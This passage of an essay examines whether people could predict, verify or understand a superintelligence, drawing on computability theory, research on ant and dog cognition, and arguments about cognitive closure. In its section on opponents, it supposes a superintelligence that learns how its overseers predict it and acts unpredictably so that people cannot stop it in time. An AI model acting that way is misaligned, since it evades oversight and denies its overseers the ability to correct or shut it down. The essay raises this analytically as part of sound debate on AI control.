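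However, nobody could use this predictor. After 100 bits, it has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for a single guess. It is impractical because it takes too long, not because it is too simple. And if a predictor has to be quick, a fairly quick opponent can again defeat it, since the opponent needs only slightly more time than the predictor it contains.

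### Rice's theorem

People who worry about a superintelligence want to know whether it will do anything terrible, which is a different task from guessing its next bit. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no general test for such behaviour is possible. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every program and input.

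No test can always tell whether a program would harm people, because such a test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program, we could write a new one that runs the original in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if the original stops. The new program harms people if and only if the original stops, so testing the new one for harm would tell us whether the original stops.

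In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice showed that the same trick works for almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. For example, no program can always tell whether two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, or whether a password checker accepts only one password. The theorem is still used in this debate, for example in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which includes a proof of it in an appendix.

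Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not settling the question for a particular program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about halting. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly stop.

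Questions about what a program will do are also decidable in principle if they have a time limit. One can find out whether a program will do something within its first trillion steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) proposes a time limit of this kind for deciding which programs count as minds. Most of what people want to know about an AI concerns some definite period, but simulation would still be hopeless in practice if the input is the state of the whole world.

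Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, also objects that Rice's theorem does not cover some of the traits people want in an AI, because these depend partly on how a program computes its answers. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a program that never touched the secret, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret. Speed can also matter, as in Fox's example of a driverless bus full of schoolchildren that is heading for a cliff, with one second to choose how to stop. A program that found the right answer a minute later would not be a moral driver. Fox concludes that nobody has yet proved that containment, morality or intelligence is undecidable.

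Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone does not prove that containment is undecidable. But a trait the theorem does not cover can still be undecidable, and Fox suspects that containment is. The argument about harm does not need Rice's theorem either. If "harm" means doing harm at any time in the future, the halting problem is enough to prove that harm is undecidable.

A better reason for hope is that engineers do not have to test arbitrary programs. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that people would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space, but that they do not face this task because they are building the machine themselves. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what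 its makers want. They propose building systems entirely from operations already proved safe. Engineers have used similar formal proofs for train scheduling.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such methods could ever be extended to a superintelligence, since they work only for restricted programs with restricted inputs. Their objection is serious, but it is a judgement about engineering, not a theorem. Russell's contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, and often understand the result poorly.

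### Deciding what very small programs do

Tiny programs give some idea of what the halting problem means in practice. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. A machine with five states and two symbols has only ten instructions. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that researchers believed about 40 five-state machines would never stop but could not prove it. Alfonseca's group thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse.

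Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled all of them in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They proved whether each of 181,385,789 machines, enough to cover every five-state case, stops when it starts on a blank tape. Since no general method exists, they wrote a series of special ones, each of which could decide a large family of machines. None of these methods worked for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for anyone to have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

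Experts had been too pessimistic about this problem before. Tibor Radó, who invented it, wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer.

The six-state case may justify the pessimism, since researchers don't know whether some of its machines ever stop and believe the question is very hard. A 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742, and predicting whether the machine stops means solving it.

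None of these machines is intelligent, so a program can be extremely hard to predict without being intelligent. Size is also a poor guide to how predictable a program is. Most everyday software is vastly bigger than a six-state machine, yet people predict it well enough to rely on it. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, but everyone is confident that it won't. They question whether the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. It might not be, but the reason would have to lie in the system's goals and abilities, because the limits from computability theory apply equally to the phone.

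### Yampolskiy's arguments from states and automata

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy also tries to show that no human could ever fully understand a much larger mind. He observes that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and that some possible minds have many more. The pigeonhole principle holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. So a person cannot have a separate mental state for every state of the larger mind.

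The counting is correct, but understanding a thing does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. A warehouse with enough blank hard disks has more possible states than any brain, yet anyone could understand it. The argument does rule out simulating the larger mind step by step inside one's head, which is one of the five senses of modelling a mind, but even there a person can add states by using paper or a computer. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy writes that one mind can understand another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. By that standard, the number of states does not determine whether one mind can understand another, as the railway timetable shows.

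Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, compares people and superintelligences to different classes of abstract machine. Finite automata, the most limited class, have a fixed number of states and no other memory. They cannot check whether every bracket in an arbitrarily long string is closed, because they may have to count more open brackets than their states can track, but a machine that also has an unlimited stack of notes can. These classes form part of the Chomsky hierarchy, in which richer machines recognise languages that simpler ones cannot. Yampolskiy argues that people will likewise fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations.

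But the result about brackets holds only if the string can be of any length. An automaton with 102 states can check brackets nested up to 100 deep, and one with more states can go deeper. Every physical computer has finite memory, so a superintelligence would strictly speaking be a finite automaton too, though a very large one. Yampolskiy concedes most of this. He writes that people and superintelligences belong to the same class in theory, "given infinite time", and that the machine's memory would only seem infinite to unaided humans, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory. People can keep track of more items by writing them down.

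One good argument remains, which is that an explanation can be too long for a person to follow. A person who reads one step per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to finish an explanation with a billion steps. Computers can help with part of the problem. Blanchard and colleagues had a computer check their proof, so mathematicians can trust it without reading what happens to each of 181 million machines. But mathematicians can trust that every step is valid without following the reasons.

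In the same paper, Yampolskiy applies the fact that some data cannot be compressed without losing information to explanations of AI decisions. A lender's AI might use a hundred facts about an applicant but name only the two most important when explaining its decision. He argues that this explanation is inaccurate because the other 98 facts also counted, and that a fully accurate one would just be a copy of the whole system. This is true if the explanation has to be a complete record of how the machine reached its decision. However, Yampolskiy's own chess example shows that a good explanation can instead prove that a decision is right. A program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The proof is complete even though it leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the program.

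### Opponents that know their predictor

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) addresses the objection that these results concern only the worst case. Yampolskiy grants that developers can fully verify a program that only plays noughts and crosses, but he argues that AI safety resembles cryptography, where the worst case determines how much protection is necessary. The comparison is fair if the system is working against the people trying to predict it. A superintelligence that knew exactly how its overseers made their predictions could deliberately act like the opponent in the diagonal argument.

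Defying every prediction would interfere with an agent's other goals. The opponent can always output the opposite bit because it has no other goal. A chess master who refused to play any move that a novice expected would have to lose whenever the novice spotted the only good move. An agent with a goal can defy predictions without hurting that goal only where several options serve it about equally well, or where surprise is itself useful, for example because it keeps people from stopping the agent in time.

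The diagonal argument also applies to a superintelligence's predictions about people. If it tells a woman in a café that she will order tea, she can prove it wrong by ordering coffee. It can avoid this by keeping the prediction to itself, since she cannot run its program in her head to find out what it predicted. It would very likely predict people much better than they could predict it, but because of secrecy, speed and knowledge. The theorems apply to every predictor that a computer can run. Fox argues that no machine that obeys the laws of physics could compute anything a Turing machine can't, so greater intelligence would not remove the limits. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the limits also prevent one AI from guaranteeing the safety of another. Because humans and superintelligences share these limits, they cannot show that humans would be to a superintelligence as ants are to humans.

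## What ants and dogs grasp of human behaviour

People who use the animal comparison usually assume that an ant knows nothing about humans and a dog next to nothing. Hal Finney questioned this on the Extropians list in July 1998. His post, included in the selection by Finney and colleagues, began with the usual argument that because insects have essentially no understanding of humans, humans could have no understanding of a posthuman mind.

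Finney objected that insects may not understand anything or even be conscious, and suggested thinking of them as "nature's robots". If so, their failure to understand is not specific to people, since they don't understand flowers or rain either. The comparison needs an ability that works well for insects in the rest of their lives but fails when they meet people.

He therefore looked for something insects can do that corresponds to understanding. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. However unthinking this behaviour is, it depends on a built-in model of the world. Finney asked whether that model predicts humans in its own terms, at the level of detail it uses for everything else. He thought it did so reasonably well. Butterflies flee from large animals, and it makes sense for them to flee from people too, since some of the people who approach want to catch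 them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived in human company. Finney concluded that people might likewise make some simple, correct predictions about how a posthuman mind would behave, even if they could not imagine its mental life.

The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half is weaker, because a species can thrive beside humans without predicting anything about them. A louse needs hair and blood, and both are there whatever the person is planning. Finney also chose insects that have done well. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, died out in the 1940s after the city built over most of its habitat. Fleeing from people presumably worked as well for the Xerces blue as for other butterflies, but it could not protect the species from losing its habitat.

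### What an ant keeps track of

Biologists have worked out in some detail what the built-in model of certain ants contains. The best-known case is path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of the way home. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* take winding routes in search of food on bare North African salt pans, then walk straight back to the nest. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* (2020) puts the longest trips at 1,200 metres. An ant needs the direction and distance of each stretch of the walk. It gets direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. The ant then combines these directions and distances into a "home vector", the direction and distance of the nest. For example, an ant that has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from home and should head 37 degrees west of due south.

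For a long time nobody knew how the ants measured distance. One old suggestion was that they keep some kind of stride count, and researchers in Tunisia tested it in the 2000s by changing the length of the ants' legs. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a straight metal channel from the nest to a feeder, where they caught some of them and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut the legs short. They then gave each ant some food to carry home and put the ant in a much longer parallel channel. An ant that thinks it has reached the nest turns round and paces back and forth in search of the entrance, so the researchers could measure how far each ant believed it had to go.

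The median centre of search was at 10.2 metres for normal ants, 15.3 metres for ants on stilts and 5.75 metres for ants on stumps. Each group had 25 ants.

A rough calculation shows how well stride counting explains this. A normal stride was 13 millimetres, so the walk to the feeder took about 770 strides. Ants on stumps took strides of 8.6 millimetres, and 770 of those cover 6.6 metres, fairly close to what the ants did. Ants on stilts took strides of 14.8 millimetres, which gives only 11.4 metres. The researchers got near the real figure for stilts only by correcting for walking speed, and they had to assume a speed to do so. A second test gives better evidence. The researchers put the altered ants back into the nest, waited until they had walked out to the feeder on their new legs, and tested them again. Both groups now searched at a little over 10 metres. Pain or clumsiness would have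 affected the ants in both tests, whereas a stride count goes wrong only if the legs change between the outward and the homeward walk. *Two distance memories in desert ants* (2018) later reported that the ants also measure distance by optic flow, the movement of the ground's image across their eyes.

In this experiment, a person also lifted every ant out of one channel and set it down in another. The ants set off at once and walked the distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. Their home vector did not register the move, because they took no strides while being carried. The person's action had a visible effect only afterwards, when the nest was not where the ants should have found it.

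Ants also distinguish members of their own colony from strangers by scent. Each ant carries a mixture of waxy chemicals called hydrocarbons on its body, and nestmates have similar mixtures because they groom and feed one another. In *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants*, Neupert, Hornung and colleagues (2018) split workers from a single Florida colony into four groups and changed the scent of three. One group received a hydrocarbon that was new to the colony's scent (A), another received A and a second new one (B), the third received a large dose of another hydrocarbon, and the fourth received nothing. Over the next four days, the team put ants together in pairs in small dishes, 360 times in all. An observer recorded whether the tested ant threatened or attacked the other ant, without knowing which group the other ant came from.

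Ants from the same group were aggressive in only 11% to 17% of encounters. Ants that had lived with both A and B were aggressive towards 39% of those that carried only A, although they were familiar with every chemical those ants carried. So a missing chemical can lead ants to treat a nestmate as a stranger, just as an extra one can. The ants that carried only A still mostly accepted ants with the colony's original scent. Neupert and colleagues infer that an ant learns several separate scents as belonging to nestmates instead of widening a single scent standard. They could observe only aggression, so they may have missed differences that ants noticed without attacking.

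The system is flexible and learns quickly, but it identifies nestmates only by familiar scent. All these ants were members of the same colony, yet many became hostile to each other after they spent a few seconds in a coated flask and were then given treated food and nest material.

An ant can detect human activity in several ways. According to *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems*, ants detect the scents that mark nestmates by touching the other ant with their antennae, or at very close range, so this system cannot detect a person standing a metre away. Its other senses can detect footsteps shaking the ground, a body blocking part of the sky, and sugar in a kitchen, but nothing in the ant represents one person as the cause of all three.

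Poisoned ant bait exposes a gap in Finney's test. A worker finds something sweet, carries it to the nest and shares it, which is the right response to everything its senses can detect. People designed the bait to exploit that response. The ant's model had predicted its surroundings well in its own terms, and it failed in those same terms once someone who knew how it worked wanted it to fail. Finney's examples of lice and cockroaches show that a crude model can be good enough when the more intelligent creature is indifferent or careless. They are poor evidence of how a crude model performs against a creature that exploits it.

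### Following a pointing finger

Dogs can learn about particular people in a way that ants can't, and they have far more opportunity to do so. Researchers have most often tested this with an experiment in which a person hides food under one of two cups, points at the correct one and lets the dog choose. A dog that ignored the gesture would be right half the time. Many studies since the 1990s found that dogs do clearly better, and researchers came to regard this as one of the most reliable findings about dogs.

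*ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment at 20 sites, using a single procedure published in advance. It also examined why dogs follow pointing. In one condition the experimenter looked at the dog, called its name and said "look!" before pointing. In the other she looked at the floor and cleared her throat before pointing. According to *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024), if dogs followed the gesture more often when addressed, as small children do, this would suggest that they take pointing as a message. If being addressed made no difference, they might simply have learned that food tends to be near human hands.

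The teams tested 704 dogs and could use the results of 455. Most of the others did not finish. The dogs chose the correct cup 53% of the time when the experimenter addressed them and pointed, and 52% when she pointed without addressing them. With so many dogs, both figures are reliably above chance, but the effects are tiny. Each dog had eight tries in each condition, so 53% is about 4.2 correct choices, compared with 4 from guessing. In a third condition, with no pointing, the dogs performed at chance, so they were not finding the food by smell. Many seem to have settled on a side, since 78% favoured the left or the right cup by a clear margin.

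The dogs barely followed pointing, so the results cannot settle what pointing means to a dog. Espinosa and colleagues do not conclude that dogs cannot follow it. Their experimenters pointed for only two seconds, with the arm further from the cup, and did not look at the cup, which may have made the gesture hard to notice. But two earlier studies, of 15 and 46 dogs, used a similar gesture that was even briefer and ended four times as far from the cup, and those dogs chose correctly about 70% of the time. Espinosa and colleagues suspect that journals have tended to publish successful results. At 12 of the 20 sites in their own study, the people holding the dogs kept their eyes open when they should have shut them, but dogs did no better at the sites where a handler could have seen where the food was.

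Dogs probably follow some kinds of pointing, but less dependably than the earlier studies suggested. How far the result extends beyond the laboratory is uncertain for other reasons too. *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication* (2025) notes that shelter dogs, which have had less to do with people, do relatively poorly, which suggests that the skill comes at least partly from experience. *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice* (2011) points out that nearly all experiments had used food, so they showed only how dogs respond to pointing when they are looking for something they want. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, partly met this objection with a task in which the experimenter pointed to an object she wanted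 and the animal had to fetch it. The 32 dogs could use the gesture, but the 20 chimpanzees could not.

### Names for things

A few dogs have learned many words. Rico, a border collie in Germany, could fetch about 200 objects by name, and Chaser, a border collie in the United States, learned the names of more than 1,000 toys. *You talkin’ to me* (2024) describes such dogs as a small proportion, though many dogs can learn to obey a limited set of commands. It also cites brain scans in which dogs responded to words they knew regardless of the speaker's tone, so even ordinary dogs do not rely on tone alone.

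Two other word-trained dogs, Paddy and Betsy, faced a harder test, in which the experimenter could name one object while pointing at another. *How two word-trained dogs integrate pointing and naming* reports that Betsy went first to the named object more often than chance when she knew the word, and relied on pointing when she did not. Paddy followed pointing under all conditions, and when a familiar word conflicted with it, he was drawn to both objects. The dogs resolved the same conflict differently, but two dogs are too few for any general conclusion.

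A dog that knows a toy's name can learn something about what a person is thinking, namely which toy they want. Chaser knows more names than many toddlers know words, but they all refer to objects that a dog can see and pick up. Learning another thousand toy names would not help Chaser understand an abstract idea such as a salary.

### What people see and what they intend

Dogs also respond to where people are looking. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments in which dogs took a person's attention into account when deciding whether to steal food, beg or obey an order. In the usual stealing experiment, someone forbids a dog to take some food and then either watches the dog or turns away. Dogs that are watched hold back more, and some sit down. Dogs may also have some idea of what a person can see from where she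 is. In another experiment, dogs did not treat a person's arm as a pointing gesture when she was looking at her watch.

Schünemann and colleagues tested whether dogs can tell an intentional act from an accident. When people succeed in what they mean to do, a dog may be reacting only to the result, so the experimenters kept the result the same. A woman fed a dog through a gap in a transparent partition, then failed to hand over the next piece of food. She either pulled it away on purpose, dropped it by accident, or couldn't pass it through because something blocked the gap. Each time, the food ended up on the floor on her side. The dog could walk round the partition and take it, and the experimenters measured how long it waited before doing so.

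Each of the 51 dogs went through all three conditions. On average, the dogs spent 43% of their total waiting time in the condition where the woman had withheld the food on purpose, 32% where she had been clumsy and 25% where the gap was blocked. If the dogs had made no distinction, each figure would have been about 33%. They seem to have expected trouble for taking food she had deliberately withheld.

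Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable*, saw two flaws in this design. Dogs at home often get to eat what falls on the floor, so dropped food may have attracted them for that reason alone. The woman had also said "ha-ha!" when teasing, "oops!" when clumsy and "oh!" when the gap was blocked, and the dogs may already have learned what tends to follow such sounds. In the new experiments the dogs could not get at the food, and the experimenter wore a mask and said nothing. She repeated the failed offer for 30 seconds while cameras tracked the dog's movements. Across two experiments with 96 dogs, the dogs became impatient sooner with a person who teased them than with one who seemed unable to hand over the food. A computer analysis of the recordings also found this difference, so it did not depend on the judgement of the people scoring the videos.

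This is good evidence that dogs distinguish the two kinds of action, but it is less clear what they take the difference to be. Someone who teases a dog moves her hand differently from someone who drops things, and a dog could have learned that a hand jerked backwards means no food. Völter and colleagues later tested whether the dogs preferred either experimenter and found no preference. A person who understood that one stranger was mean and the other clumsy would probably have preferred the clumsy one.

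### Reading minds or reading cues

Throughout this research, scientists disagree about whether dogs attribute simple mental states to people, such as seeing or wanting something, or learn many rules linking what people do to what happens next. A dog that responds to a person's open eyes may understand that the person can see, or it may have learned that open eyes often go together with being scolded.

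In one experiment on imitation, dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw. They copied the paw if the demonstrator's mouth was free, but used their mouths if it was holding a ball. The dogs seemed to have reasoned that the demonstrator used its paw only because its mouth was full, so they had no need to do the same. According to Schünemann and colleagues, later work suggested that the ball had distracted the dogs from what the paw was doing. There is similar doubt about dogs' own signals to people. *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2025) finds that looking back and forth between an owner and an out-of-reach toy meets several of the usual criteria for deliberate communication, but that dogs do not elaborate on a signal that has failed, and that conditioning may explain the rest.

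The dispute matters less than one might expect for predicting what people will do. In a familiar situation, a dog that knows the rules will do as well as a dog that knows what its owner wants. In a new situation, a dog that knows what its owner wants can still guess what she will do, whereas a rule covers only cases like those in which the dog learned it. But dogs are bad at such guesses. Schünemann and colleagues report that dogs have trouble recognising a goal that a person has not made explicit, and that they help only when she communicates clearly what she wants, or when they want it too.

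Dogs also have trouble with the physical connections people use to get things done. They easily learn to pull a string to get a treat on the end of it if the string lies straight in front of them. But they tend to paw at the spot nearest the treat when the string runs at an angle, and they often pull the wrong string when two cross. A dog can see the whole string and still not use the fact that one end moves the other. Much of what people do depends on longer series of connections, most of them out of sight.

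### The suitcase

Suppose a woman is flying to another city to sign a contract for her employer. The evening before, she takes out a suitcase and starts to pack. Her dog stops eating, follows her from room to room and finally lies down across the doorway.

The dog is right that its owner is about to go away. It probably learned this by simple association, because the suitcase has come out several times before and she was gone by the next day each time. Trainers who treat dogs for distress at being left alone reverse this learning by telling owners to pick up the keys or put on a coat many times a day and then stay at home, until the dog stops reacting. This weakens the association between the keys and the absence without requiring the dog to revise any belief about where its owner goes.

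Schünemann and colleagues distinguish intentions in action from prior intentions, which helps to describe what the dog is missing. An intention in action guides what somebody is doing now, such as putting a shirt into a case. A prior intention is a plan that commits somebody to doing something later, such as catching the 9:40 flight tomorrow. Dogs may well recognise intentions in action. Schünemann and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether animals other than humans can even have prior intentions, let alone attribute them to others. The dog correctly expects its owner to leave, but nothing in the research suggests that it does so by attributing a plan to her.

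The five senses of modelling a mind give the dog very different marks:

| Sense | What the dog achieves |
|---|---|
| Predicting her actions | Partly: she will close the case, put on her shoes and go out of the door |
| Predicting the outcomes she brings about | Only that she will be gone, which is a side effect of the trip |
| Knowing her general nature | A little: she feeds it, opens doors, has habits and moods, and usually comes back |
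| Following her reasons | No: it has no concept of a job, a flight or a contract |
| Simulating her thinking step by step | No |

The dog can predict the next few things its owner will do but has no idea what they are for. Yudkowsky's airport passenger was in nearly the opposite position, since he could not predict a single turn of the drive but knew where it would end. He would still have been right if a road had been closed, because his friend would have found another way round. The dog's predictions depend on its owner doing what she has done before. It will be upset for no reason if she packs the same case with old clothes for a charity shop, and if she leaves for a month with only a handbag, it will wait by the door that evening as usual.

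The dog also has no way to learn in advance whether its owner will be home tomorrow. She may spend half an hour on the phone in the same room, discussing whether to cancel her trip. The dog can hear everything that will decide this, and it will get up if she mentions a walk, but it cannot understand the discussion about the trip.

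## The argument that some ideas lie beyond human thought

A dog cannot follow its owner's telephone call because it lacks the concepts. Some philosophers and scientists think that people likewise lack the concepts to understand some truths about the world. If they are right, a superintelligence might think in terms that no human could learn, and people could not follow its reasons even if it explained them.

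The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Every other species has concepts that its members cannot form.
2. The human brain is also finite, and it also evolved.
3. So there are probably concepts that humans cannot form.
4. A mind built differently could form some of them, and a superintelligence might be such a mind.

*Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, a post on the popular blog Wait But Why, makes a stronger version of the argument. Humans and chimpanzees are very similar species, it argues, so if a chimpanzee could never grasp certain things even with a million years and great teachers, there *must* be things that the smartest group of humans could never grasp. The similarity doesn't make this certain, because similar species can differ in what they can do at all. Humans can hold conversations, for example, which no chimpanzee can do.

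### The prime-number maze

The best-known example of a concept that an animal cannot form comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used it in a January 2014 lecture at the Vatican, *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*. Rats can learn complicated mazes. But suppose a rat finds food only if it turns right at every junction whose number is prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) and left at all the others. Chomsky holds that no amount of training will teach a rat this maze, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. In a later conversation, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he adds that there is no way to give it the concept.

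Chomsky cites no experiment. A rat might memorise the first ten turns as a fixed sequence without learning the rule, so a real experiment would need to test whether it then turned right at junctions 11 and 13 and left at 12 without any training there. Only 25 of the first 100 numbers are prime, so a rat that always turned left would still be correct at 75 of the first 100 junctions, and it would have no way to tell its 25 errors from bad luck.

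Chomsky then asks why humans should be any different, unless they are "some kind of angels". Whatever enables an organism to develop in one way prevents it from developing in others. The genes that give people arms and legs also keep them from growing wings, and he expects the same of mental capacities. Critics call this view "the new mysterianism", a label from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, but Chomsky thinks "truism" would be a better name. He distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot, and adds that mysteries are always relative to an organism. Prime numbers are a mystery for rats, for example, and ants may know by instinct something that is a mystery for humans.

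The comparison with wings suggests an objection, since people cannot grow wings and yet they fly. Chomsky accepts that people using instruments can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees. A hiker with a compass and a notebook can calculate the route home that a desert ant gets from counting its strides. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, argues that the limits of an unaided mind do not settle what it can do with help. Chomsky's side can answer that instruments help only a creature that can already form the idea of what they are for, so a pocket calculator would be no use to the rat. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on which concepts a creature can form, and general remarks about finite brains are not enough to establish that.

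### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea precisely in 1989. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn argued that humans are cognitively closed to whatever natural property of the brain produces consciousness. He did not think this property was especially strange, and a mind that formed concepts differently might understand it easily.

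The definition is stricter than it looks. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, dispute McGinn's conclusion but draw three conditions out of his argument:

- The obstacle must lie in the thinker. Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, whatever brain they have, so that does not count.
- It must hold in principle, so a problem that people have merely not solved yet does not count either.
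- It must be complete, leaving people unable to reach any true theory of the thing.

An explanation that is merely too long to read does not count, since every idea in it might be a familiar one.

McGinn's list of closed problems includes consciousness, free will, the self and meaning, and he offers a reason why these should be closed. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and consciousness does not seem to be put together from brain cells in that way. If he is right about how people think, his argument rests on more than a comparison with animals. But the evidence that these problems are closed is mostly that they still baffle people, and such bafflement has ended before. Chomsky recalls that in 1927 Bertrand Russell noted that nobody could yet reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. The reduction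 never came, because physics changed soon afterwards, and the new physics fitted the old chemistry.

Other philosophers reached similar conclusions without relying on a list of hard problems. Jerry Fodor argued that any mind with built-in limits on the concepts it can acquire will be unable to think some thoughts, a condition he called "epistemic boundedness". In a 1986 book, Thomas Nagel noted that people whose mental age never passes nine cannot come to understand the general theory of relativity. He thought that the rest of humanity might be similarly limited compared with other beings.

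Nagel's comparison is better than the one with the rat because it survives a reply that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made to arguments of this kind. Dennett pointed out that a rat cannot even pose the question about prime numbers that it fails to answer. People can explain at length what puzzles them about consciousness, so consciousness is not to humans what primes are to rats. This is a strong objection to lists like McGinn's, since anyone who puts a problem on such a list has already understood part of it. But a nine-year-old can ask what happens inside a black hole and be unable to follow the answer. Dennett's reply also does not apply to ideas that nobody has ever thought to ask about.

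### Wolpert's essay

David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, is interested in ideas of that kind. In a version of his essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Santa Fe Institute excerpts, he writes that his dog can sit on command and fetch a ball. But he suspects that it cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food is made from processed rocks, or that the white lines in the sky come from machines made of similar rocks. He wonders whether the dog could ever know that such ideas exist.

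Wolpert's longer version, *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022, revised 2024), extends the comparison down to the paramecium, a single-celled creature that lives in ponds. A paramecium cannot answer questions about physics, or even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether some other mental tool, as basic as question and answer and just as necessary for understanding the world, is forever beyond people. He sets aside the famous impossibility theorems of mathematics because mathematicians can describe what those theorems put out of reach, which means it is not unimaginable.

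Wolpert gives several reasons for expecting such gaps, some much stronger than others. One is that brains use more energy per gram than almost any other organ, so natural selection should have left humans with little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savannah. Any ability that was useless there but essential for a complete science should therefore be missing. But by the same reasoning, humans should be unable to do quantum theory. Wolpert recognizes this problem and suggests that people got so far through a feedback loop, in which tools such as writing extended their minds and the extended minds made better tools. He suspects, though, that the loop has only enlarged people's original abilities without adding any new kind. That is possible, but he offers no way to tell a new kind of ability from a great enlargement of an old one.

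Another reason is statistical, and Wolpert admits that it is crude. Of all the other species that have ever lived, every one lacks some ability necessary to understand physical reality in full. Laplace's rule of succession says that if all of *n* cases so far have had a feature, then

probability that the next case has it = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

With only 1,000 species this comes to 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%, and billions of species would bring it far closer to certainty. But the rule assumes that the next case is like a random draw from the same population. No other species has written a physics textbook, so the same calculation would make it 99.9% certain that humans haven't either. Humans are so unusual in the respect at issue that the number of other species is weak evidence about them.

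Wolpert's most original argument is that language and mathematics are narrow, though people usually cite them as proof of how far human thought can reach. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human conversation has the same form. Either the deepest laws of nature luckily fit the format people evolved for conversation, or people notice only those parts of nature that fit it. Wolpert imagines an ant that can state the rules of the universe only in pheromone trails and thinks itself lucky that they can be stated that way.

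The narrow form may matter less than he supposes. Chomsky uses a related argument against the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that human progress has no bounds. Chomsky replies that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. Yet a translator can put most of the meaning of a Greek sentence into English. Chomsky's other example is that the whole numbers are infinite but leave out most of the numbers on a ruler. The square root of 2 is one of the missing numbers, yet we can name it by writing a 2 under a root sign. Most of the missing numbers have no finite description, so no human can single one out. But the software of a digital computer also consists of finite rows of symbols. If this is the limit on human thought, a superintelligence running on digital computers would share it.

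Wolpert nevertheless expects AI systems to surpass people. He predicts that they will soon make agreements with each other through "smart contracts", programs that carry out a deal automatically, and that people will be unable, even in theory, to compute the results. But he relies on limits of computability that also apply to the AI systems.

### Picturing and representing

Wolpert acknowledges that mathematicians have studied infinitely long sentences and proofs, but he replies that their finite texts only "point at" such things and do not bring them inside anyone's mind. Much of the dispute depends on whether pointing is enough, and Vlerick and Boudry draw the most useful distinction here. A mind is *representationally* closed to something if it can never produce a true theory of it, and *psychologically* closed to a theory if it can never grasp it intuitively. They accuse McGinn of using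 evidence of psychological closure to conclude that humans are representationally closed.

Four-dimensional geometry is a good illustration. Nobody can picture a fourth direction at right angles to length, breadth and height, but students calculate with one routinely. A point on a flat sheet takes two numbers, a point in a room takes three, and a point in four-dimensional space takes four. Pythagoras's theorem extends in the same way, so the distance between two points that differ by a, b, c and d in the four directions is

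distance = √(a² + b² + c² + d²)

From this a student can work out facts about a four-dimensional cube that she will never see:

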